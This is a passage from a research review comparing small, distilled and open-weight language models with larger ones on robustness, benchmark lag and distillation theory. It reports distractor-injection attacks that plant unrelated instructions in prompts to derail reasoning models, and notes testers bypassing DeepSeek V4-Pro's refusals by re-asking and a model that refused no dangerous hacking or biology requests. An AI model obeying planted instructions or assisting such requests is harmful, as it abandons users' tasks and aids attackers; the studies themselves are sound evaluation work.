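The benefit of size also depends on which altered sentences the model is tested on. Qwen3.5 27B averaged 77.9 on AdvGLUE, compared with 70.0 for the 4B model, but on the much larger AdvGLUE++ it led by only 61.7 to 60.2.

### Smaller models under the names of larger ones

Deniz and colleagues list several proprietary systems, including GPT-5 and Claude-4.5, as frontier models. An appendix gives the exact versions, most of which are the smaller or cheaper models in their families.

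| Name in the results | Model tested | Altered wording |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 77.2 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | 71.6 |
| Grok 4 | Grok 4 Fast | 70.3 |
| Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 68.3 |
| Grok 3 | Grok 3 mini | 66.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.8 |
| Claude-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62.7 |
| Claude-4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.6 |

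Gemma 4 31B scored 75.2 on altered wording, higher than every model in this table except Gemini 3 Flash. That is a good result for a downloadable model, but it does not show that Gemma matches the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. The proprietary models were tested in November and December 2025, so they include none released in 2026.

The substitution affects other conclusions too. Deniz and colleagues report that the privacy score fell by 21.7 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and treat this as a change between generations. But they compared a full-size model with a mini model, so size could explain some of the fall.

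Some small models matched GPT-4o, the only full-size proprietary model on the list, on altered wording. GPT-4o scored 62.6, Gemma 3 4B scored 62.1, and Qwen3.5 4B scored 65.1. Nearly all of Qwen's lead comes from one of the ten tasks, the AdvGLUE++ version of MNLI, where Qwen scored 60.2 and GPT-4o scored 35.8. GPT-4o scored about 4 points higher than both small models on unfamiliar style.

OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss model scored 66.3 on altered wording, and its 20-billion-parameter model scored 65.9. On unfamiliar style they scored 85.0 and 83.7. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues had found a much wider gap between the same two models on BoolQ, where the larger one gave the same answer to all 24 versions of a question far more often. Both findings can be right, because two models may answer the same share of altered questions correctly while one changes its answer more often between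 versions of a single question.

A fuller test of parity would pair a small model with the largest member of its family, confirm that they score equally on unaltered questions, and then attack both with the same effort. Howe and colleagues come closest to meeting the first and last conditions, but only for classifiers. Deniz and colleagues compare models that people use, but do not report their scores on unaltered questions.

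### Distillation in the Qwen and Gemma families

Small models in a family are often distilled from the large ones, so comparing sizes can also mean comparing training methods. Alibaba's Qwen3 family, released in 2025, is a clear example. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the two flagship models, with 32 and 235 billion parameters, went through four stages of post-training, including fine-tuning on long reasoning and two stages of reinforcement learning.

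Alibaba distilled the other six models instead. Five of them have 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the sixth has 30 billion but uses only about 3 billion for each token. Alibaba first used off-policy distillation, training the models on answers that the teachers generated both with and without long reasoning. It then used on-policy distillation, with one of the two flagship models as the teacher.

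According to the report, this method gave better results than putting a small model through all four stages, in a tenth of the computing time. Alibaba used the method again for the small models in Qwen3-VL, a family that also accepts images. The scores in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) show how much parity between sizes can depend on the test. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models that answer without long reasoning scored 46.6 and 45.9 on AIME 2025, but 30.4 and 46.3 on the chat test Arena-Hard.

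In Qwen3, the models with up to 14 billion parameters are distilled and the 32-billion-parameter model is not. This weakens one of Deniz and colleagues' controls, because they say that the models within each family they compare, including Qwen3, had the same post-training and differed only in size. A difference in robustness between the 32-billion-parameter model and the smaller ones could come from either size or distillation.

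There is less evidence that Qwen3.5's small models were distilled. logdew's *The Qwen3.5 Small Series Shock*, an unofficial blog post, reports that Alibaba trained them with both off-policy and on-policy distillation from larger models. Qwen's own model card for the 4B model highlights large-scale reinforcement learning. The blog post may be right, since a model can be trained with both distillation and reinforcement learning, but Qwen3.5's good scores are only tentative evidence about distilled models.

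Gemma 3 is better evidence. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) reports that Google used distillation in both pretraining and instruction tuning, along with reinforcement learning. Google pretrained the 12-billion-parameter model on 12 trillion tokens. On aiXamine's altered-wording tests, that model scored 68.6, one point above Llama 3.3 70B. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 62.1, compared with 56.9 for Llama 3.1 8B.

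Distillation by itself therefore does not make a model collapse when the wording of its input changes. If it did, Gemma 3 should have had low scores like those of DeepSeek's January 2025 students. The scores are still consistent with a narrower version of Deniz and colleagues' explanation, in which the cause is off-policy distillation without a later on-policy stage, because Gemma 3 had a different and much longer course of training. Distillation may still have harmed Gemma 3 to some degree, but checking this would require a second copy of the model trained without a teacher.

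### Distracting text

A prompt can also mislead a model by giving it another task. In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues at Amazon (2025) inserted unrelated tasks, from simple sums to programming problems, into users' prompts, with instructions to work on those instead of the original task. They measured how often six reasoning models still completed the original task. The table shows the range of accuracy over five kinds of inserted task.

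| Model | MMLU-Redux, clean | MMLU-Redux, distracted | MATH-500, clean | MATH-500, distracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.0 | 84.9–89.9 | 98.0 | 69.2–95.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | below 1 | 96.1 | below 1 to 3.5 |
| R1 student of Llama-3.1-8B | 63.2 | 17.1–58.8 | 87.2 | 56.7–77.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | below 1 to 12.8 | 94.4 | 8.5–31.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.3 | 7.9–23.1 | 93.4 | 5.7–55.4 |
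| Phi-4-mini-reasoning (3.8 billion) | 74.9 | 2.8–15.1 | 91.2 | 8.3–38.3 |

MMLU-Redux is a corrected selection of 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Random guessing would get about a quarter of them right, so a score near zero means the model was no longer answering the questions. These results mostly measure whether a model obeys the inserted instruction, not whether it has lost the ability to do the original task.

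Qwen3-4B did better than Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Redux with all five kinds of inserted task, but the other results are mixed and don't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the smaller model was consistently more robust. The study also used MATH-500 and tests of following instructions, using software tools and judging other models' answers. Across the 25 combinations of test and inserted task, Qwen3-4B did better in 13 and Qwen3-8B in 10, and both scored below 1% in the other two. On MATH-500, the smaller model's higher average comes entirely from the inserted programming problems.

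Doubling the size of the model does not seem to have helped. The two models are well matched, since their clean scores are close and Alibaba distilled both in the same way. Both were very easy to distract. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose size Anthropic has not disclosed, did much better, so the problem is avoidable.

The contrast between R1 and its distilled 8-billion-parameter student is larger and more surprising. R1 has over 80 times as many parameters and higher clean scores, but its accuracy fell almost to zero on both tests in the table, while the student still solved between 57% and 78% of the MATH-500 problems.

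The student may have resisted the inserted hostile instructions partly because it was worse at following instructions of any kind. Its clean score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, was 56.4, compared with 88.0 for R1. This can't be the whole explanation, because Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored even lower (43.3) and was easily distracted, while Claude scored highest (93.1) and was not. A well-trained model can evidently follow its original instructions and ignore the inserted ones.

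Zhang and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes models easier to distract. They compared the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 before and after such training, but their text and table contradict each other. The table shows higher accuracy for every kind of inserted task after training, so the comparison does not support their argument unless the columns are swapped.

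Further fine-tuning made a much larger difference than size. Zhang and colleagues collected prompts with inserted tasks and had three other models, including gpt-oss-120b, answer them. They kept about 5,100 correct answers in which the model ignored the distraction, and fine-tuned the small models on these. This was itself a form of off-policy distillation. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on distracted MMLU-Redux questions rose from 13.7% to 60.7%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 4.5% to 55.8%. The R1 student started higher but improved less, from 30.2% to 38.5%.

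The training prompts contained the same kinds of inserted task as the tests, so the gains may be smaller against new kinds. Howe and colleagues' classifiers gained less from training when the attacker only moved a string from the end of a text to the beginning. Still, the Qwen3 results are direct evidence that a small model can become more robust by learning from text that other models wrote, if the text includes examples of the attack.

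## Open-weight models on public and private benchmarks

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, warned federal agencies in a memorandum that foreign groups, mainly in China, were distilling leading American models without permission. He wrote that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks", according to Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models*. The memorandum names no company, and the quoted passages give no scores.

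Some indirect evidence comes from comparing open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. Many of the leading open models are Chinese. If open models fall further behind closed models on secret test questions than on public ones, Kratsios's description becomes more plausible.

### The allegations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their models on text from its Claude models. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is 20 times the 800,000 examples on which DeepSeek trained its R1 students, although an exchange is not necessarily a training example. Anthropic described distillation itself as legitimate and noted that companies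 routinely distill their own models into smaller ones, but it objected that the three companies had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions. That month, OpenAI told a House committee that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distill American models.

These accounts come from the companies that say they were copied. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the public record does not yet show how much any particular developer's models depend on distillation. The day before the memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would require the government to identify who carried out such campaigns and how.

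### Measuring a lag in months

A 2026 analysis compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. The team that did the analysis runs one of the benchmarks. Open models trailed closed ones by about 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones.

The team divided each benchmark into thresholds, usually every five percentage points. For each threshold, they counted the months between the release of the first closed model to reach it and the release of the first open model to reach it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, reached several new thresholds, and DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, reached some of the same ones. The lag for those thresholds is 130 days, or about 4.3 months, and the team recorded it under R1's release date. If the same two models crossed several thresholds on one benchmark,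 the team counted only one.

A lag measured this way shows how long ago closed models reached a level that an open model has just reached. It excludes thresholds that no open model has reached, and it does not predict when open models will match today's best closed model.

The method can also give a longer lag than comparing the best scores would. Suppose three closed models scored 40% in January, 45% in April and 50% in July, and an open model released in October scores 51%. If no earlier open model had reached 40%, the lags are 9, 6 and 3 months, which average 6, even though the open model passed the best closed score after only 3 months.

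### Why the private tests may show a longer lag

One possible reason is contamination, which would raise scores only on the public tests. But the two groups of tests also differ in other ways, including who produced the scores. An appendix to the analysis, written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, grades each benchmark on whether one independent tester ran all the models with comparable settings.

| Source of the scores | Public tests | Private tests |
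|---|---|---|
| One independent tester, comparable settings | 3 | 3 |
| Mostly so, with reservations | 2 | 5 |
| Largely self-reported or not comparable | 4 | 0 |

All four benchmarks in the last row are public. About 70% of the scores on one of them, GSM8K, come from developers' own reports, and developers tend to choose settings that suit their models. If makers of open models did this more than makers of closed ones, open models' lag on public benchmarks would look shorter than it is, even if nobody had trained on the questions.

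The public and private benchmarks also differ in subject. When the team grouped the benchmarks by skill, open models had the longest lag in reasoning, but all three reasoning benchmarks were private. Open models may be weaker at that kind of reasoning, or keeping the questions private may affect the results. These three benchmarks can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Hosting problems could lengthen the measured lag of open models behind closed ones on private benchmarks. To keep their questions secret, some testers run Chinese open models through outside companies that promise not to store the prompts. Bugs in that hosting can lower a model's scores slightly without anyone noticing. Some private tests may also favour closed models. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a set of difficult maths problems, and the makers of the ARC-AGI puzzles expose some of their questions when they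 test closed models through the developers' services.

Few benchmarks test every important model, so the team discarded a data point if an untested model would probably have reached the threshold first. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these decisions, and the researchers overruled some of them, always to keep a data point it had rejected. They also acknowledge that the first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky run, which favours closed models if testers run more closed models than open ones.

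A cleaner comparison would use public and private questions from the same test. Artificial Analysis found a negligible difference between the two on AA-Omniscience, which suggests that publication has had little effect there. Older benchmarks could still be affected, because developers have had longer to train for them.

The lag can differ greatly between benchmarks, even for the same models. R1 reached some of o1-preview's thresholds in about four months but did not catch up with it on WeirdML, a private test in which models write code to solve unusual machine learning problems. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, no open model had matched o1's advance on that test after 11 months.

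### Other estimates

In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open model lagged the leading model by an average of four months on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from January to late May, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better.

The measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores, recalculated the index each time, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. If it had required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag would have been six months. Epoch AI also thinks its figure may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers sometimes don't release their strongest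 models.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses its own tests of hacking ability. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the strongest open model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, it performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025, AISI had measured open models as 6 to 10 months behind closed ones.

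DeepSeek V4-Pro had a larger difference between the two kinds of test. On the short tasks it matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, but on the network attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been among the leaders in hacking. Its score on short tasks would have overstated its ability to carry out a long attack. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it cannot tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or long-term planning. AISI also ran the open models through outside hosts and made no special effort to maximize their performance, so their true lag may be slightly shorter.

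On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. This difference fits the memorandum's complaint that such products cost a fraction as much, but a low price doesn't show that a developer saved money through distillation.

Several groups published newer estimates of how far behind open-weight models are in the second half of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. A test of furniture assembly from photographs, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, found a lag of about 7 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an Epoch AI index of hacking ability and a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3. The latest figures are from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1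 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

| Date in 2026 | Tests | Lag of the best open models, in months |
|---|---|---|
| May | Index of many benchmarks | 4 (6 under a stricter rule) |
| July | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| July | Simulated network attacks | just under 7 |
| September | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 |
| September | Furniture assembly | about 7 |
| October | Index of hacking ability | 6–7 |
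| December | Artificial Analysis scores | about 3 |

These figures come from different methods, so not every difference between rows is a difference in ability. In particular, the figures don't show that the lag in hacking grew from July to October.

Whether the lag is shrinking or growing also depends on the tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the lag on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index fell from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months more recently. In June 2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended a similar trend linearly and predicted that the lag would reach zero on the date in its title. Raschka used Artificial Analysis's scores to calculate a lag of 93 days for that same date. The analysis of 17 benchmarks instead found that the lag was shortest around R1's release in January 2025 and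 has grown since.

An average can also hide a weakness. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index at its launch in October, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The index combines ten tests, including programming, difficult science questions and AA-Omniscience (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2, warns on Interconnects that a model can do dramatically worse on one test without a reader of the average noticing. For example, Qwen3.5 27B has a good overall score but a weak result on AA-Omniscience.

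### Tuning to tests, or less computing power

The lag may be longer on private benchmarks because developers of open models tune them more heavily to public ones, an explanation Epoch AI considers plausible. The 17-benchmark analysis tentatively attributes the difference to a mix of training for the tests and failing to remove test questions from the training data. It adds that large closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers, and speculates that the lag on real work is longer still. None of these researchers could inspect the training data.

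Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Anson Ho, emphasises computing power, and reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A developer with less computing power can run fewer experiments and must train smaller models or train them for less time. Copying a rival's methods also takes time. If a new training run lasts three months, a developer that understood a rival's advance on the day of its release would still be three months behind.

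Ho thinks distillation helps to close this gap, but by less than a factor of ten. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen2.5 models, the students' MATH scores would otherwise have taken at least hundreds of times as much pretraining computation, by Ho's rough comparison, but their scores on GPQA's science questions would have taken only several times as much. MATH scores alone would therefore greatly overstate what the students gained. Ho guesses that, across a broad range of skills, distillation reduces the computation a developer needs several-fold.

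<br>

The evidence for that guess is thin. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but other parts of its training also contributed. Ho also cites votes in which people preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time. As with the imitation models of 2023, these votes may reflect style as much as ability. Ho notes that the mini models do considerably worse on some benchmarks, especially those that require a lot of knowledge.

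The two views are compatible. A shortage of computing power would put open models behind on every kind of test, and tuning would then shorten the lag only on public tests. Computing power alone could explain the whole pattern only if the private tests required abilities that depend more on it, which is possible because the two groups of tests differ so much in subject.

### Size, distillation and safeguards

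Most of these estimates concern very large models, such as R1. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models' performance within a year. These models are closer in size to the students in earlier sections, but this estimate does not separate distilled models from others either.

No one outside the companies knows how much the open models learned from closed ones. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 led the open models on the hacking tests, but Z.ai was not among the three companies that Anthropic accused in February. In a commentary first published by Lawfare, Sokhansanj urges policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes before they restrict models because of it. A longer lag on private tests is consistent with Kratsios's claim about distilled models, but tuning a model to public benchmarks without any distillation would produce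 the same lag.

A lag in months also measures general performance, not resistance to attack. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and biology tasks, but the model refused none of the requests for help with offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro refused occasionally, and the testers got past its refusals by asking again.

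According to ASIS International, Kratsios blamed distillation for part of this problem, writing that it allows foreign developers to "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. The SaferAI result does not test that claim. As with DeepSeek's R1 students, the model may have had little safety training, and anyone who downloads an open model can often remove its refusals with further training, whether or not the model was distilled from another company's.

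## Explanations for the gaps and training changes that test them

A small model that matches a large one on standard tests may do worse elsewhere for four main reasons. It may have too few parameters. Its training prompts may have covered too few kinds of task. It may have learned only from text its teacher generated, without practice in recovering from its own mistakes. Finally, its developers may never have trained it to resist attacks and refuse harmful requests, or may have undone that training later. A different change should help in each case, so researchers can test each explanation by making that change and keeping everything else the same.

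### Too few parameters for a smooth fit

A model is robust to small changes in its input if its output changes slowly. For numerical inputs, the Lipschitz constant L measures how fast the output can change. It is the steepest slope of the function the model computes. Moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.1 if L is 1, but could change it by 1 if L is 10.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy data smoothly takes many more parameters than fitting it at all. Suppose a model with p parameters trains on n examples, each made of d numbers, and the labels are partly random. If the model fits those labels more closely than their randomness should allow, then with high probability

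$$L \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Here σ² is the variance of the random part of the labels, ε is how far the model's average squared error falls below σ², and ≳ omits constant and logarithmic factors. A model can fit the labels with about n parameters, but it needs about nd parameters to keep L near 1.

If a model perfectly fits 1,000 examples of 100 numbers each, with labels of 1 or −1 decided by coin toss, ε/σ is 1. Its L must then be at least about 10 with 1,000 parameters, about 2 with 25,000, and about 1 with 100,000.

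The proof is a counting argument. On the kind of data the theorem assumes, a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere, so any one such function fits all n coin tosses with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions. For one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², which gives the formula above.

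This limit also applies to distilled students, because it holds for every function a student can represent, however the student learned it. Bubeck and Sellke also consider a student made by setting most of a large network's parameters to zero. Only the remaining parameters count, and the original network's size helps only by a logarithmic factor. But the limit covers only models that fit the noise, so a student that learns from a teacher's probabilities might avoid it if the teacher has already averaged the noise out.

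As a rough check, Bubeck and Sellke looked at earlier experiments on MNIST, a set of 60,000 small images of handwritten digits. Networks trained to resist attacks jumped from about 10% to 90% accuracy under attack at around 200,000 parameters, and reached 95% at about 3 million. The images have 784 pixels, but handwritten digits vary in far fewer independent ways. If that number is between 15 and 150, the theorem requires roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison "highly speculative".

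The theorem does not transfer directly to language models because it concerns inputs that can change by tiny amounts. Text changes by whole characters, and one changed word can reverse a sentence's meaning. The condition about fitting noise probably fails too, since Phi-4 trained on about 700 tokens per parameter, far too many to memorise. A student model fine-tuned repeatedly on a small dataset could still meet that condition.

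The theorem also assumes isoperimetry, a condition on how the inputs are spread out, which may not hold for text. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a weaker limit for arbitrary data, of order √(n/p), without the factor of d. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension to common classification losses, which brings the theory closer to language models, but the other differences remain.

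If size were the main cause of fragility, smaller students would be less robust after the same training, and no change in training would close the whole gap. The evidence from Howe and colleagues' classifiers is mixed. Even the smallest learned to resist the attack used in their training, but large ones were often more robust when the attack changed.

### How many facts a model can store

Size limits factual knowledge more directly. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies, each with a random birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. Because the facts were random, the researchers could calculate how much information a model must have stored to answer at its measured accuracy. After enough training, models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter.

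Each biography contains about 48 bits, not counting the name, and a third of that is the birth date. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters could store roughly 4 million of them. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used random data and a different method and got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter.

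Models reach 2 bits per parameter only if they see each fact about 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. It fell another twentyfold when seven eighths of the training tokens were useless text, but only by half if a special token marked the useful text. Quantizing a full model to 8 bits did not reduce its capacity, but quantizing to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. A 4-bit model might therefore keep its score on reasoning tests and still lose obscure facts.

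If storage limits what small models know, newer ones should get better at reasoning but not at recalling obscure facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested this with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, size explained 91% of the variation in scores. Among 100 models with known release dates, scores at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li would have expected 1.29 points a month if factual knowledge had improved as fast as reasoning.

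Test scores follow model size partly because Li dropped any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. This filter is less likely to explain why newer models did no better than older ones of the same size.

Phi-4 may be weak on obscure facts because they appeared too rarely in its training text, which would fit Microsoft's trials with different mixtures of text. Limited storage capacity alone does not explain the weakness. At 2 bits per parameter, phi-4 would have room for 28 billion bits, twice Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate for the knowledge in Wikipedia and textbooks.

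### Training prompts that cover too little

A student learns from its teacher's outputs only on the prompts its developers chose. Many students could match the teacher on school arithmetic but not on contest problems, and training on arithmetic alone does not favour one that matches it on both. If this causes the gap, training on a wider range of prompts will narrow it, while using a better teacher will not help much.

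Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested both changes in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026). They used on-policy distillation to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher. On GSM8K and MATH-500, which they treated as familiar, the students averaged 99.3% of the teacher's score. On the harder AMC and AIME contests, the students scored 3.7% lower than Qwen3-8B had before distillation, even though the teacher generally did better there than the original Qwen3-8B.

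The researchers then replaced 10% of the GSM8K training problems with problems from OpenR1, a broader collection. The resulting student beat the original Qwen3-8B on all five tests. It also equalled the teacher on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, solving 26 and 25 of the 30 problems, respectively, at least once in eight attempts. The earlier AIME results were averages over eight attempts, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Training on broader mathematics also made the contests less unfamiliar to the student, as intended, so the result is weak evidence about performance on tasks that nobody anticipated.

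A smaller experiment gave the researchers control over pretraining as well. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then made a teacher from it by reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14. They measured how much of the teacher's improvement reached a student that started from the same model:

$$\text{share transferred} = \frac{s_{\text{student}} - s_{\text{start}}}{s_{\text{teacher}} - s_{\text{start}}}$$

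The student's accuracy was 93–96% of the teacher's on problems with 11 to 14 operations, but only 76–86% on problems with 15 to 17, which neither model had trained on. The teacher had learned something that worked on longer problems, and the student had picked up only part of it.

Students can also learn two skills without learning to combine them. Wang and colleagues used one teacher for code and another for long documents. The student improved on both, but its score on questions about long pieces of code stayed at 44, while its teachers scored 50 and 58. A student that learned coding and tool use did a little better at combining them. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, it went from solving 6.6% of the problems to 8.1%, but its teacher solved 9.8%.

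Other experiments found much broader transfer. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, gave DeepSeek's 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter R1 students further on-policy training on English mathematics problems. The students also improved on Chinese problems, on chains of several problems and on programming. Training on problems the teacher never solved helped as much as training on those it always solved, so the students must have learned ways of reasoning rather than answers.

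This broad transfer occurred mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model. A stronger teacher from a different base model produced a weaker 7-billion-parameter student, with almost no gain on chains of problems. The researchers attribute the difference to shared origin, but size could also explain it. In their main comparisons, the related teachers were the same size as their students, while the unrelated teachers were two to five times larger than theirs. Small students usually learn from much larger teachers, so the less favourable result with unrelated teachers is more relevant to them.

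Broad transfer can also do harm. A teacher that was worse at science than its student lowered the student's GPQA score below its starting point, even when all the training prompts were about mathematics. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect with specialist teachers made from Qwen3-8B itself. The teachers had lost an average of 11.4 points on the unfamiliar contests, and their students lost 8.6.

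### How mistakes build up in a long answer

Off-policy training gives a student no practice in continuing after its own mistakes. Suppose the student picks a wrong token with probability ε at each step as long as everything before it is right. In the worst case, every token after the first mistake is wrong too. In an answer of T tokens, a first mistake at token t then produces T − t + 1 wrong tokens. When εT is small, the first mistake is about equally likely to fall anywhere, so the expected number of wrong tokens is roughly

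$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon\,(T-t+1) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \approx \frac{\epsilon T^2}{2}$$

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives T²ε as the general upper limit for a learner that imitates an expert. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives the same growth rate for language models trained off-policy.

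Ross and colleagues reduced the problem by having the learner act while the expert labelled each situation with the right action, so the learner trained on situations that its own mistakes had created. If its error rate in those situations is ε and one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost, the extra cost over T steps is at most uεT. On-policy distillation applies the same idea to text. The table uses an assumed error rate of one in 1,000 and, in its last column, an assumed five spoiled tokens per mistake.

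| Length of answer (tokens) | Expected wrong tokens, no recovery | Limit, with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 1,136 | 10 |

The growth slows in long answers because the number of wrong tokens can't exceed the answer's length. The middle column is also a worst case. DeepSeek's R1 students often go back and correct a step, so one mistake need not make the rest of the answer wrong. If the teacher can't recover from a student's mistake, u may be as large as the answer's length, and on-policy training loses its theoretical advantage.

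More recent theory shows that off-policy training need not have this problem. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed imitation with the logarithmic loss, the loss used in off-policy distillation. If the student can represent the teacher exactly and the score for a whole answer has a fixed range, the amount of training data the student needs does not have to grow with the answer's length. Without further assumptions, training on the student's own outputs can't improve on this.

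A student much smaller than its teacher probably cannot represent it exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, proved that errors can then grow with length again. For any method that adds up a loss token by token, the ratio of the trained student's error to that of the best possible student of the same kind can grow at least in proportion to the length of the answer. This includes methods that train on the learner's own output, so on-policy distillation does not fully solve the problem. Having too few parameters and accumulating mistakes may therefore be parts of the same problem.

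### Off-policy and on-policy students on harder tasks

If missing practice causes the gap, an on-policy student should beat an off-policy one on unfamiliar tasks, and by more when answers are long. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) compared the two approaches by distilling 8-billion-parameter Llama models into a 1-billion-parameter model. They separately varied who wrote the text, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters), and trained each version three times.

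On familiar tasks in medicine, science and arithmetic, the source of the training text made almost no difference to accuracy. The best on-policy setting averaged 72% and the best off-policy setting 73%. The direction of the KL divergence mattered more. Accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% with forward KL, but ranged from 35% to 72% with reverse KL, the usual choice for on-policy training.

The researchers trained the students on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, with three numbers per puzzle. On harder puzzles with four numbers, the on-policy students had 10–15% higher accuracy with either direction of KL. Experiments with Qwen2.5 models showed a similar trend.

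This advantage did not always last. After further reinforcement learning on four-number puzzles, the best-performing students were some of those distilled off-policy, even though they had started near 0%. A developer who plans to do this reinforcement learning has less reason to use on-policy distillation first.

The experiments provide less evidence about long answers, because the teachers' answers averaged only 94 to 135 tokens. On mathematics problems with answers averaging 622 tokens, on-policy training with reverse KL gave the best MATH-500 score, as the theory would predict. But Piskorz and colleagues ran each setting only once, and R1's students write answers thousands of tokens long. The researchers also didn't test altered wording, so their results don't settle Deniz and colleagues' claim that off-policy distillation makes students fragile by collapsing their entropy.

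On-policy training can also change how much of the teacher's style a student copies. When Piskorz and colleagues told a teacher to reason in Spanish, nearly all the students switched to Spanish, but those trained on-policy with reverse KL mostly kept to English. Training this way might also have limited style copying in the imitation models of 2023, which picked up ChatGPT's style faster than its ability.

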